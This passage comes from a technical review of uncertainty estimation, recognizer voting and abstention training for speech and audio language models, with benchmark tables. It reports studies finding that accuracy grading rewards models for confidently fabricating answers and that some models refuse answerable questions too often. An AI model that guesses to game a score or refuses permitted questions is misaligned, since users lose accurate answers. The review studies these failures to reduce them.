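If a service doesn't return probabilities, the share of answers in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$. This version is called *discrete semantic entropy*. Suppose a model answers a question about a drug dose ten times, with six answers of 5 mg, three of 10 mg and one of 50 mg. The entropy is

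$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the score on six language models and five sets of questions, ranging from trivia to biology and arithmetic. Its average AUC for finding wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. The discrete version did about as well as the full one.

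The grouping step can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in one answer and as 1 October 1998 in two others, the method put them in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Long texts need extra steps because two biographies of the same person may just cover different facts. The researchers split each long text into single claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question.

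They designed the score for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and state that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

### Tests on models that take audio

*P(True)* is an alternative that takes less compute. A program prompts the model with the question, the model's answer and an instruction to say whether that answer is true. The probability the model assigns to "true" is the confidence score. Farquhar and colleagues also included the model's other sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples in the prompt. Their average AUC for P(True) was 0.698.

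Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, compared five scores on three models that answer questions about audio (two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, and Audio Flamingo 3). For their version of P(True), they asked only whether the audio supports the answer. The other four scores use ten sampled answers per question. Two are the full and discrete forms of semantic entropy. The remaining two use token probabilities. Predictive entropy is the average negative log-probability of the sampled answers, and normalized entropy divides this by the number of tokens.

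Four of the benchmarks test general understanding of speech, music and other sounds. AQUA-Bench includes questions that can't be answered from the audio, and Audio-Hallucination tests whether a model reports sounds that aren't in the audio. The table shows the AUC for detecting wrong answers, as an average for the general benchmarks and as a range across the three models for the other two.

| Score | General benchmarks | AQUA-Bench | Audio-Hallucination |
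|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.71–0.83 | 0.75–0.78 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.70–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.52–0.89 | 0.44–0.71 |
| Normalized entropy | 0.64 | 0.62–0.81 | 0.69–0.78 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.62 | 0.55–0.81 | 0.66–0.75 |

On the general benchmarks, the first three scores were clearly better than the two based on token probabilities. This ranking did not hold on AQUA-Bench and Audio-Hallucination, which are closer to fabrication. On AQUA-Bench, P(True) was the best score for Audio Flamingo 3 but the worst for the smaller Qwen model, for which normalized entropy was best. On Audio-Hallucination, P(True) did worse than guessing for Audio Flamingo 3. Semantic entropy was the safest choice, but it was not the best score for any of the three models on AQUA-Bench.

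A high AUC also doesn't guarantee a useful system. Audio Flamingo 3 answered only 18% of AQUA-Bench correctly. With P(True), which had an AUC of 0.89, accuracy averaged over all levels of abstention was still only 40%.

### When one pass is enough

Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, found that sampling was often unnecessary. They tested four models on the same general benchmarks and AQUA-Bench, using multiple-choice questions that the models had to answer starting with the option letter. The probability of that first token had an average AUC of 0.740, compared with 0.708 for discrete semantic entropy, which required ten extra answers.

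For multiple-choice questions, the first token's probabilities already show how the model divides its confidence among the options, while sampling only estimates those probabilities roughly. If the model gives option B a probability of 0.95, ten samples will all be B about 60% of the time. If it gives B a probability of 0.99, they will all be B about 90% of the time. When all ten samples are B, the entropy is 0 in both cases, although the answer is more likely to be right when its probability is 0.99.

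The result is compatible with Kuan and colleagues' findings, because their token-based scores covered every token of the sampled answers and so also reflected the choice of wording. But the two studies conflict on self-evaluation. For the larger Qwen2.5-Omni on the general benchmark MMAU, Kuan and colleagues report an AUC of 0.82 for P(True), while Grace and Wang's check modelled on it reached only 0.58. Another of their prompts, which asked whether the audio supported the answer, had an AUC of 0.91 for one model on AQUA-Bench and 0.27 for another. P(True) therefore seems too sensitive to the model and set-up to rely on without testing.

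Grace and Wang also found that accuracy depended on the position of the correct answer. On AQUA-Bench, Audio Flamingo 3 was right 54.5% of the time when the correct answer was among the first four options, but only 19.7% when it was the fifth. The benchmark normally puts the option to abstain fifth, which may explain the model's very low accuracy in Kuan and colleagues' test.

When the researchers removed the answer options, average accuracy across four of the benchmarks fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. Semantic entropy then had an average AUC of 0.697. The highest entropy of any single token in the answer did almost as well, at 0.694, and needed only one pass. The first token alone was less informative, because an open answer may begin with a word such as "The".

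Token probabilities can still miss uncertainty that sampling reveals. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a very small model that chose the wrong option, D, with a token entropy of zero. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Sampling from the original probabilities would almost certainly have given D every time, so the samples must have been drawn with different settings, such as a higher temperature. This suggests that sampling results depend on how much randomness a developer adds.

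### What happens without the audio

Grace and Wang then removed the audio but kept the question and the options. A good uncertainty score should rise sharply, because the main evidence is gone. Average discrete semantic entropy rose only from 0.54 to 0.67. Ten random picks from four equally likely options would typically give about 1.2 nats, so the models' answers were still concentrated on particular options.

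The scores also became worse at finding errors. The AUC fell from 0.740 to 0.632 for first-token probability and from 0.708 to 0.614 for discrete semantic entropy. Removing the question instead lowered the AUC for first-token probability by only 0.010, perhaps because options such as "a dog barking" show what the question is about. The scores therefore depend on the audio, but they are least reliable when it provides no evidence, which is when fabrication is most likely.

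One remedy is to compare the model's answer with the answer it gives when the input is silence. One such score had an average AUC of about 0.73 and needed only one extra pass, which stopped after a single token. *Residual Stream Contrast* applies the same idea to Whisper's activations.

Grace and Wang also tried showing models their own uncertainty scores and asking them to revise their answers. Numerical feedback lowered accuracy by 10 to 12 percentage points, and asking the models to reason first lowered it further.

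### Errors that repeat

The main weakness of repeated sampling is that a model can produce the same fabricated output every time. The entropy is then 0, as it is for a correct answer that never varies.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They took wrong answers to trivia and science questions from four language models and sampled 15 more answers to each question. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original, they classed the error as self-consistent. Semantic entropy had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The AUC can fall below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have the lowest possible entropy by definition, while some correct answers vary a little.

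Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that repeated across samples. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of their remaining errors. The same problem occurs with speech. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* that semantic entropy was no better than chance at predicting which unanswerable questions a model would answer.

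Whisper's stock phrases are likely to be a problem for the same reason. If it assigns a high probability to "thank you for watching" over music, most samples will contain the phrase. Repeated runs at temperature 0 normally give the same transcript, so a developer has to add randomness for the comparison to be useful. The method is better suited to the long invented passages that Koenecke and colleagues found, which tended to change between runs.

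A second model can help, because different models often make different errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues passed each answer through a second model and trained a probe on that model's activations. Combining this probe with one on the first model raised the AUC for detecting self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. The gains tended to be largest when the second model was larger and from a different family.

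### Voting across recognizers

Speech researchers have combined different recognizers since the 1990s. A transcript has essentially one correct wording, so a program can compare the outputs word by word without grouping them by meaning. In 1997, Fiscus, in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*, described a method called ROVER, short for Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction. It aligns the transcripts into the slots of a confusion network, with a blank where a recognizer wrote nothing. Each candidate $w$ in a slot then gets a score:

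$$\text{score}(w) = \alpha\,\frac{N(w)}{N_s} + (1-\alpha)\,C(w)$$

$N(w)$ is the number of recognizers that output the word, $N_s$ is the total number of recognizers, and $C(w)$ is the average or highest confidence those recognizers gave it. The weight $\alpha$ and the confidence of a blank come from training data. If one recognizer wrongly outputs "thank you" and two others output nothing, the blank wins two to one when all votes count equally.

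Fiscus combined the outputs of five recognizers whose word error rates on telephone conversations ranged from 44.9% to 50.2%. Voting alone reduced the rate to 39.7%, and adding confidence scores reduced it to 39.4%. Voting helped because the recognizers made errors in different places. It can also add errors, because several wrong recognizers can outvote the only correct one.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that ROVER was the most common way to combine recognizers in two recent competitions. In *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer*, Petrocheilos, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested ROVER on both ordinary speech and recordings without speech.

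| Recognizer | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate, noisy Greek | Word error rate, noisy English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's bilingual model | 0.0% | 26.6% | 17.7% |
| Adapted Canary | 1.8% | 22.9% | 20.2% |
| Adapted Whisper | 100.0% | 25.0% | 138.6% |
| Vote between the first two | 1.0% | 21.9% | 16.1% |
| Vote among all three | 1.0% | 21.6% | 19.0% |

Voting removed almost all the text that Whisper invented, but the combined system still did worse on non-speech audio than the bilingual model alone. In the two-way vote, the remaining fabrications came from clips where Canary output words and the bilingual model correctly output nothing. The developers later removed these fabrications by adding a rule that discards all text when the bilingual model detects silence. This rule works because that model detects silence well, and it has little to do with agreement between models.

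The vote also recovered missing words. When two people spoke at once, the bilingual model left out close to 40% of the words. Voting with Canary reduced the word error rate on this speech from 53.4% to 37.9%.

Whether voting removes invented words depends on the details of the rule. *Sommelier* (2026) uses three recognizers to produce training transcripts with fewer fabrications. It accepts a word if at least two of them wrote it, and otherwise keeps Whisper's version. Unless two blanks also count as agreement, this rule keeps any word that Whisper invented where the other two recognizers wrote nothing. A separate filter removes heavily repetitive samples, but it does not catch an invented sentence that appears only once.

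### Shared inventions

Voting works best if recognizers make errors independently. Suppose three recognizers each write "thank you" on 2% of silent clips. If they do so independently, at least two will make this error together on about 0.12% of silent clips. If all three make the error on the same clips, they will agree on 2%, and voting will remove none of these errors.

HALAS gives reason to doubt that the errors are independent. Barański and colleagues listed the phrases that each of the seven recognizers invented, and thirteen appeared in all seven lists: "you", "okay", "thank you", "good", "the", "thank", "but", "that", "yeah", "and", "ahead", "question" and "you know". When recognizers agree on one of these phrases, they may therefore all have invented it.

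The lists combine invented phrases from many clips, so they don't show how often recognizers invent the same phrase on the same clip. Measuring this would require labeling a random sample of clips, because HALAS leaves out those on which the recognizers agreed.

Different recognizers are less likely to produce the same invented text when it is long, so voting should remove an invented recipe more reliably than an invented "okay". The three standard versions of Whisper produced very similar sets of invented phrases, so voting among them would work poorly. The phrases from NVIDIA's Parakeet differed most from those of the other recognizers.

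### Agreement in document reading

Models that read text from images face a similar task, since a page also has one correct transcription. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, assume that correct readings tend to agree with each other and wrong ones differ. For ordinary text, they count the character changes needed to turn one model's output into another's. They use these counts to compute a score that is low when the models agree.

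The score was tested on 1,000 PDF pages that people had graded for accuracy. Comparing each transcription with a second model's reading gave an F1 of 48.0 to 51.3%, depending on the second model. When the same models instead judged each transcription directly against the page, F1 was 36.1 to 40.0%. Comparison was much better at identifying the worst transcriptions (65 to 70%, against 48 to 55%). With two of the three models, direct judgement was better at identifying nearly perfect transcriptions.

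The researchers also built a system that combines the models' outputs when they agree and sends the page to a stronger model when they don't. In one test, it sent 7.3% of inputs to the stronger model. ROVER did badly in their comparison on tasks other than transcription. On questions about documents, it scored 50.7, while the best single model scored 87.5. Free-form answers can be worded in many ways, so their words don't align for a vote.

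Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested both kinds of agreement on invoices and advertising order forms. They asked each of two models five times for details such as amounts and dates. Agreement among the five answers detected wrong values with AUCs from 0.54 to 0.73. The confidence the model stated in a single answer did slightly better in four of six comparisons. They explain that many errors were systematic, so the model misread the same value the same way each time.

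Checks against the page itself worked much better. Using features such as image quality, the value's position on the page and a separate program's reading of the text together raised the AUC to between 0.91 and 0.996. Combining the two models changed the AUC by less than 0.01 in either direction. Agreement may add little once a system has direct evidence from the input.

### Computation and delay

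The methods differ greatly in how much extra work they need for each input.

| Method | Extra work |
|---|---|
| First-token probability | none |
| Comparison with silence | one pass that stops after one token |
| P(True), as Kuan and colleagues used it | one pass over the audio and the answer |
| Semantic entropy | ten answers and up to 90 checks of meaning |
| Three-way voting | two more recognizers |

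The program compares each new answer, in both directions, with one member of each existing group. Ten identical answers therefore take only 18 checks, while ten different answers take 90, because the program has to compare all 45 pairs.

A system can generate the samples in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation. A voice assistant still has to finish the samples and compare them before it speaks. For recorded interviews, a delay hardly matters, but transcribing every hour of audio ten more times may cost too much.

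A system can save computation by using an easily computed score to decide which inputs need more processing. Kuan and colleagues sent only uncertain questions to a slower mode, in which the model described the audio and then reasoned step by step. This used 24% to 64% of the tokens needed to reason about every question. It helped only when the slower mode was more accurate than the faster one. On one benchmark, reasoning lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, and using it only for uncertain questions also made the results worse.

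Several small models can also run faster than one large one. Zhang and colleagues report that three 7-billion-parameter models outperformed a single model of more than 70 billion parameters and ran 3.5 times as fast. Petrocheilos and colleagues ran their voting system on live audio within their limit for delay. They did not deploy voting for overlapping speech, partly because they could not reliably detect the overlaps in real time.

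## Letting the model decline to answer

Users sometimes ask a speech language model questions that can't be answered from the recording, and the right response is to say so. If the model declines such questions itself, a developer needs no separate confidence score, but the model must first detect that the answer is missing.

### One sentence permitting "I don't know"

Nesterenko and colleagues tested this task on Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model, and on a two-step system in which Whisper transcribed the recording and Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only language model, answered from the transcript. Both systems gave free-form answers, without a list of options that might have suggested abstaining.

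Their main test had 376 questions about paragraphs that 40 people had read aloud. The recordings contained answers to 141 of the questions but not to the other 235. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose writers were told to make the unanswerable questions look answerable. Qwen2-Audio can process only 30 seconds of audio, so the researchers cut every recording to that length and kept an answerable question only if the shortened recording still contained its answer.

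Each system ran with two prompts. The plain prompt instructed the system only to listen and answer. The other instructed it to use only information from the audio and to reply with a supplied sentence if the information was missing. In the table, a fabrication is any substantive answer to an unanswerable question.

| System | Abstention permitted | Fabrication | Over-refusal | Correct answers to answerable questions |
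|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | no | 94.0% | 0.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio | yes | 69.8% | 0.7% | 79.4% |
| Transcribe-then-answer | no | 87.2% | 0.7% | 72.3% |
| Transcribe-then-answer | yes | 67.7% | 11.3% | 68.8% |

Letting the systems decline to answer reduced each one's fabricated answers by about a quarter. Qwen2-Audio refused only one of the 141 answerable questions, but it still invented answers to 164 of the 235 unanswerable ones. The transcribe-then-answer system invented answers to about as many of the unanswerable questions and also refused 16 answerable ones.

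Similar instructions have worked much better on text. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a refusal instruction alone eliminated fabricated answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a 50-item test, but both models also declined 10% of the answerable items. That test is small, and its answerable and unanswerable questions were probably easier to tell apart than those in SQuAD 2.0.

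### How synthesized speech reversed a conclusion

In an earlier test, Nesterenko and colleagues got a very different result. They asked 100 questions about passages read by a text-to-speech program. A language model wrote most of the questions, including all 40 unanswerable ones, and people checked them. When allowed to abstain, the transcribe-then-answer system fabricated answers to only 2.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 6.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen2-Audio fabricated answers to 17.5% of the unanswerable questions and refused 61.7% of the answerable ones.

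This seemed to show that speech language models such as Qwen2-Audio fail at reasoning rather than at recognizing speech. The transcript came from the same audio, so if a text model could detect from it that an answer was missing, the audio must have contained enough information to decide.

The results from the human recordings did not support this conclusion, but those recordings also came with different questions. To separate the effect of the voice from that of the questions, the researchers took 214 of the SQuAD questions, 126 of them unanswerable, and asked each one about both a synthesized and a human reading of the same paragraph. The table shows fabrication rates when abstaining was allowed.

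| System | Synthesized voice | Human voice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Transcribe-then-answer | 11.1% | 65.9% |

The change of voice made no statistically significant difference to Qwen2-Audio's fabrication rate, but it multiplied the other system's by six. Only that system had a transcription stage, so the researchers attribute the difference to Whisper, which transcribes synthesized speech more accurately. In the human recordings, Whisper transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" as "Can Balik". Garbled names readily explain why the text model refused more answerable questions, but it is less clear why they would make it answer more unanswerable ones. The researchers did not trace individual cases.

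For Qwen2-Audio, the questions mattered far more than the voice. Its fabrication rate rose from 17.5% on the model-written questions to 78.6% on the SQuAD questions, with synthesized speech in both tests. The passages and their lengths also differed, so the questions may not account for the whole rise.

A developer who tests a voice assistant with synthesized speech and generated questions could therefore greatly overestimate how often it will decline when it should. The size of the error may differ for other systems, because both systems tested used Qwen models, the synthesized voices came from one program, and the human speakers were reading English aloud instead of talking freely.

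### A probe that runs before the first word

Permission to abstain applies equally to every question. A better system would identify the questions on which the model is about to invent something. Nesterenko and colleagues tried this by probing Qwen2-Audio's activations after the model had processed the recording and the question but before it had written a token. Unlike the probes on finished transcripts, which need the text first, this one could stop an answer before any of it reaches the user.

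To train the probe, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and recorded the share that were wrong. Any substantive answer to an unanswerable question counted as wrong. The probe is a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the share of wrong answers from the activations. They trained and tested it only on the 235 unanswerable questions, so that it could not score well merely by learning which questions were unanswerable.

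The best version, which used the last position of the prompt in layer 16, had an AUC of 0.773 for predicting which questions the model would answer anyway. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the ten answers vary in meaning, had an AUC of 0.506, about the same as chance. For 92% of the questions, the model either answered in all ten samples or declined in all ten. The researchers conclude that it invented the same answer each time, which would leave no variation for semantic entropy to measure. However, the 92% figure is based only on whether the model answered, so some of the invented answers may have differed.

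Probes that averaged activations over the audio positions did no better than chance. The useful signal seems to appear when the model combines the question with the recording, rather than when it encodes the sound.

The evidence for the probe is thin. Only 25 of the 235 questions were negative examples, which the model tended to decline, so the 95% interval for the AUC is wide, from 0.671 to 0.863. The AUC of 0.773 is also somewhat optimistic because it is the best of sixteen configurations, although several others scored between 0.73 and 0.77. Training and test data had to be separated by passage. When questions about the same passage could appear in both, AUCs were near 1 in cases where a proper split gave roughly chance.

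The most important missing figure is the over-refusal rate. The study left out answerable questions because grading the samples would have taken another 1,410 calls to a language model, and it did not run the probe as a filter. Developers therefore can't yet tell how many good answers the probe would block.

### Low fabrication through heavy abstention

Newer models also often fabricate answers when a question is misleading or unanswerable. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips of speech, music and other sounds. Half were context questions, which contain a false assumption about the clip, for example by asking how many times a cat meows in a recording of a doorbell. The other half were knowledge questions, which ask for facts beyond the clip. Some can't be answered, such as which microphone recorded a breaking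 glass, and others cite an invented reference book.

A language model with web search checked each response for unsupported claims. The two best models had almost the same overall fabrication rate, but for different reasons.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-Omni | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, context | 37.2% | 9.5% |
| Speech, knowledge | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Other sounds, context | 50.6% | 62.6% |
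| Other sounds, knowledge | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| Music, context | 56.8% | 73.6% |
| Music, knowledge | 38.5% | 35.2% |
| Overall | 36.1% | 36.5% |

Qwen2.5-Omni had low fabrication rates on knowledge questions about speech and other sounds while declining to answer roughly three-quarters of them. Many of those refusals were right because the questions were traps, but some of the questions were about obscure facts that do have answers. The judge counts a plain refusal as free of fabrication, so a model that declined all 12,000 questions would get a perfect score. The benchmark can identify models that fabricate, but a companion test of ordinary questions is needed to identify those that refuse too often.

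The first row matters most to users of a recognizer. Gemini rarely accepted a false statement about what someone had said, while Qwen2.5-Omni did so more than a third of the time.

Soi and colleagues also tested ways to reduce fabrication without training. The most successful, audio-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the audio and subtracts one set of token scores from the other:

$$\tilde{z}_t = \gamma\, z_t(\text{audio, question}) - \delta\, z_t(\text{question only})$$

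The correction lowers the score of tokens that the model would have written without the audio, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set its strength. The method lowered the overall rate from 74.8% to 56.0% for MiMo-Audio and from 50.5% to 32.8% for Kimi-Audio, but only from 36.1% to 35.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Another method, which intervened only where the next token's entropy was high, changed each model's rate by less than one percentage point, as one would expect if the models produce invented content with high confidence.

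The researchers also found that two earlier audio benchmarks could count a model as hallucinating when it admitted uncertainty or corrected a false assumption, because the benchmarks compared each response with a reference answer. Human annotators found far fewer hallucinations in the same responses.

### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading is one reason models keep inventing answers. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers checked, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth might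 score abstaining below a flawed answer.

Word error rate has a similar bias. Where someone spoke, it penalizes leaving out a doubtful word as much as mishearing it, so guessing doesn't worsen a recognizer's score.

False answers can arise when a language model first learns to predict text, because some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern that it could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong at this stage is at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the expected error rate on birthdays is at least roughly 20%. Later training could teach the model to decline these questions, but developers choose their data and methods partly by benchmark scores, which favour guessing.

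The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > t$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. For a confidence threshold of $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. Designers of telephone systems used the same calculation to set rejection thresholds, but they penalized misunderstandings instead of wrong answers.

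Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They added a check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. The first pair of columns shows accuracy under ordinary grading. The second pair shows the average score when the question included scoring rules equivalent to a penalty of 1 point.

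| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Penalized score, no check | Penalized score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors for every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it every time. The penalty reversed that judgement, even when the researchers applied it without telling the models. Telling the models about the penalty let them adjust to it. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when it was told the rule, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

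### Objections to the argument

A confidence target works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. Stating the rule was not enough, because the models overestimated their chances. Qwen2-Audio's consistent fabrications pose the same problem, since an invented answer given with full confidence will pass any threshold. A new scoring rule would reward developers for fixing overconfidence but would not provide a method for doing so.

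Other critics doubt that companies would want the result. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* predicts that users would soon leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30% of their queries. Tangermann, in *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, reports a similar argument from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, that AI companies have no economic incentive to fix the problem. The 30% is extrapolated from the theory, not measured on everyday questions. A company could also set a low target for casual use and a high one for medical questions. Still, the critics are right that over-refusal has a commercial cost, and no benchmark rule removes it.

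Benchmarks may also be only part of the reason models guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that developers train models on human ratings, and that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Such training would encourage guessing even if every benchmark penalized it. Kalai and colleagues show that benchmarks reward guessing, but not how much of the guessing this causes.

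They also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model could learn to behave well on tests that state one and still guess in ordinary use. They add that scoring answers as right, wrong or withheld doesn't account for hedged answers and penalizes a harmless error as much as a dangerous one.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also use the same scoring rule in training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer it produces and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned more. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" could substantially reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But a fixed reward or penalty trains the model to use a single confidence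 threshold. With a penalty of 1 point, the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% sure, and a hospital that wanted 90% would have to train another model.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained one model to follow whatever target the prompt states. An earlier attempt had failed, because the model behaved the same way at every target. They traced the failure to a routine step in the training method, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward $R_i$ with the group's average:

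$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

The result $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. The table shows its values for a group of six right answers and two wrong ones, with and without division by the standard deviation $\sigma_R$.

| Target | Reward, right / wrong | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.58 / −1.73 | 0.5 / −1.5 |
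| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 0.58 / −1.73 | 2.5 / −7.5 |

With the division, the ninefold penalty has exactly the same effect as the small one. This happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome, and most groups had one or two. Removing the division restored the difference between targets, but the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1, so the highest targets can outweigh the rest. The researchers therefore multiplied all rewards by $(1-p)^b$, where $p$ is the target, and raised $b$ gradually from 0 to 1 during training. This shrinks all rewards for a given target by the same factor, so the best decision stays the same.

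As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. When the researchers told it to answer every question, it was almost as accurate as a model trained without abstention.

Results depended on the subject. On competition mathematics, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones. On SimpleQA questions, which the model could answer correctly less than 5% of the time, its accuracy fell short of the target by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.39 for the model without abstention training. Training made the model decline more of these questions but did not teach it to recognize the few it could answer.

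An alternative is to train the model to state a numerical confidence and let a program compare it with a threshold. He and colleagues compared their method with one of this kind, using a score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones across all targets. Their method did better with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.188 against 0.146) and worse with the 4-billion-parameter one (0.153 against 0.173). The model trained to state its confidence did so only in steps of 0.1, so a user could not set a finer threshold.

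Some training methods already include another source of confidence. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the critic, a network that predicts the reward during training, and finds that its final prediction is a strong baseline confidence score. It also explains why abstaining on part of an answer is hard. If a program replaces one doubtful step of a mathematical solution with "I don't know", the later steps no longer make sense.

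For systems that answer from retrieved documents, *CalibraRL* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right. It reduced calibration error by an average of 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions.

How well abstention training works also depends on why a question has no answer. *TIAR* (2026) reports that models declined 96% to 100% of questions whose answers nobody knows, but only 46% to 47% of questions with a false premise. False premises are a particular risk for a speech system, because a user who misremembers a call may ask about something that nobody said.

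A bare refusal doesn't help the user much. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to refuse and then name the missing information or ask a clarifying question. A voice assistant trained this way could tell a caller that they hadn't mentioned a dose.

These studies all trained text models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to abstain often fail to do so in new subject areas, and that later fine-tuning can weaken this ability. A developer who adapts such a model to medical calls, for example, would have to test again whether it abstains when it should.

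### Leading models on difficult questions

Some benchmarks now penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) contains difficult factual questions in business, law, health and other fields. Its score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. On accuracy alone, Fable 5.1 comes first with 68%.

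The published figures are enough to work out how Carbon and Fable 5.1 differ. Fable's accuracy and net score imply that 22% of its answers were wrong. Carbon gave a wrong answer to 11% of the questions it did not get right. This is its hallucination rate, from which its share of wrong answers can be calculated.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
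| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Fable answered more questions correctly, but it was wrong more than four times as often. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the penalty for a 75% confidence target, the same responses would score about 45 for Carbon and 2 for Fable. Carbon's responses are also relevant to the prediction in Live Science, because this leading model already withholds a full answer on more than 30% of questions, although these questions are far harder than most everyday queries.

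Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but a model can also lower this rate by declining to answer many questions. The benchmark can't measure how many of those questions the model could have answered correctly.

Leading models have improved quickly on this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best scores were only slightly above 0. The company has since made the benchmark harder by removing questions that had become too easy. Its questions are in text and test recall, so a high score does not show that a model will detect when a recording doesn't contain the answer to a question.

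## Setting the threshold and handling what is withheld

To use a confidence score, a developer has to choose a cutoff and decide what to do with output that scores below it. Both choices depend on how much harm an error can do. Medicine is a good example because AI scribes record and transcribe consultations and draft the clinical notes, and a wrong dose or an invented allergy in a note could injure a patient.

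### Weighing an error against a check

Suppose a clinic can pay someone to listen to any segment of a recording. Let $p$ be the probability that the segment's transcript contains an error, $C_e$ the cost of an error that reaches the patient's record, and $C_r$ the cost of a check. Skipping the check has an expected cost of $p\,C_e$, so the clinic should check when

$$p\,C_e > C_r, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

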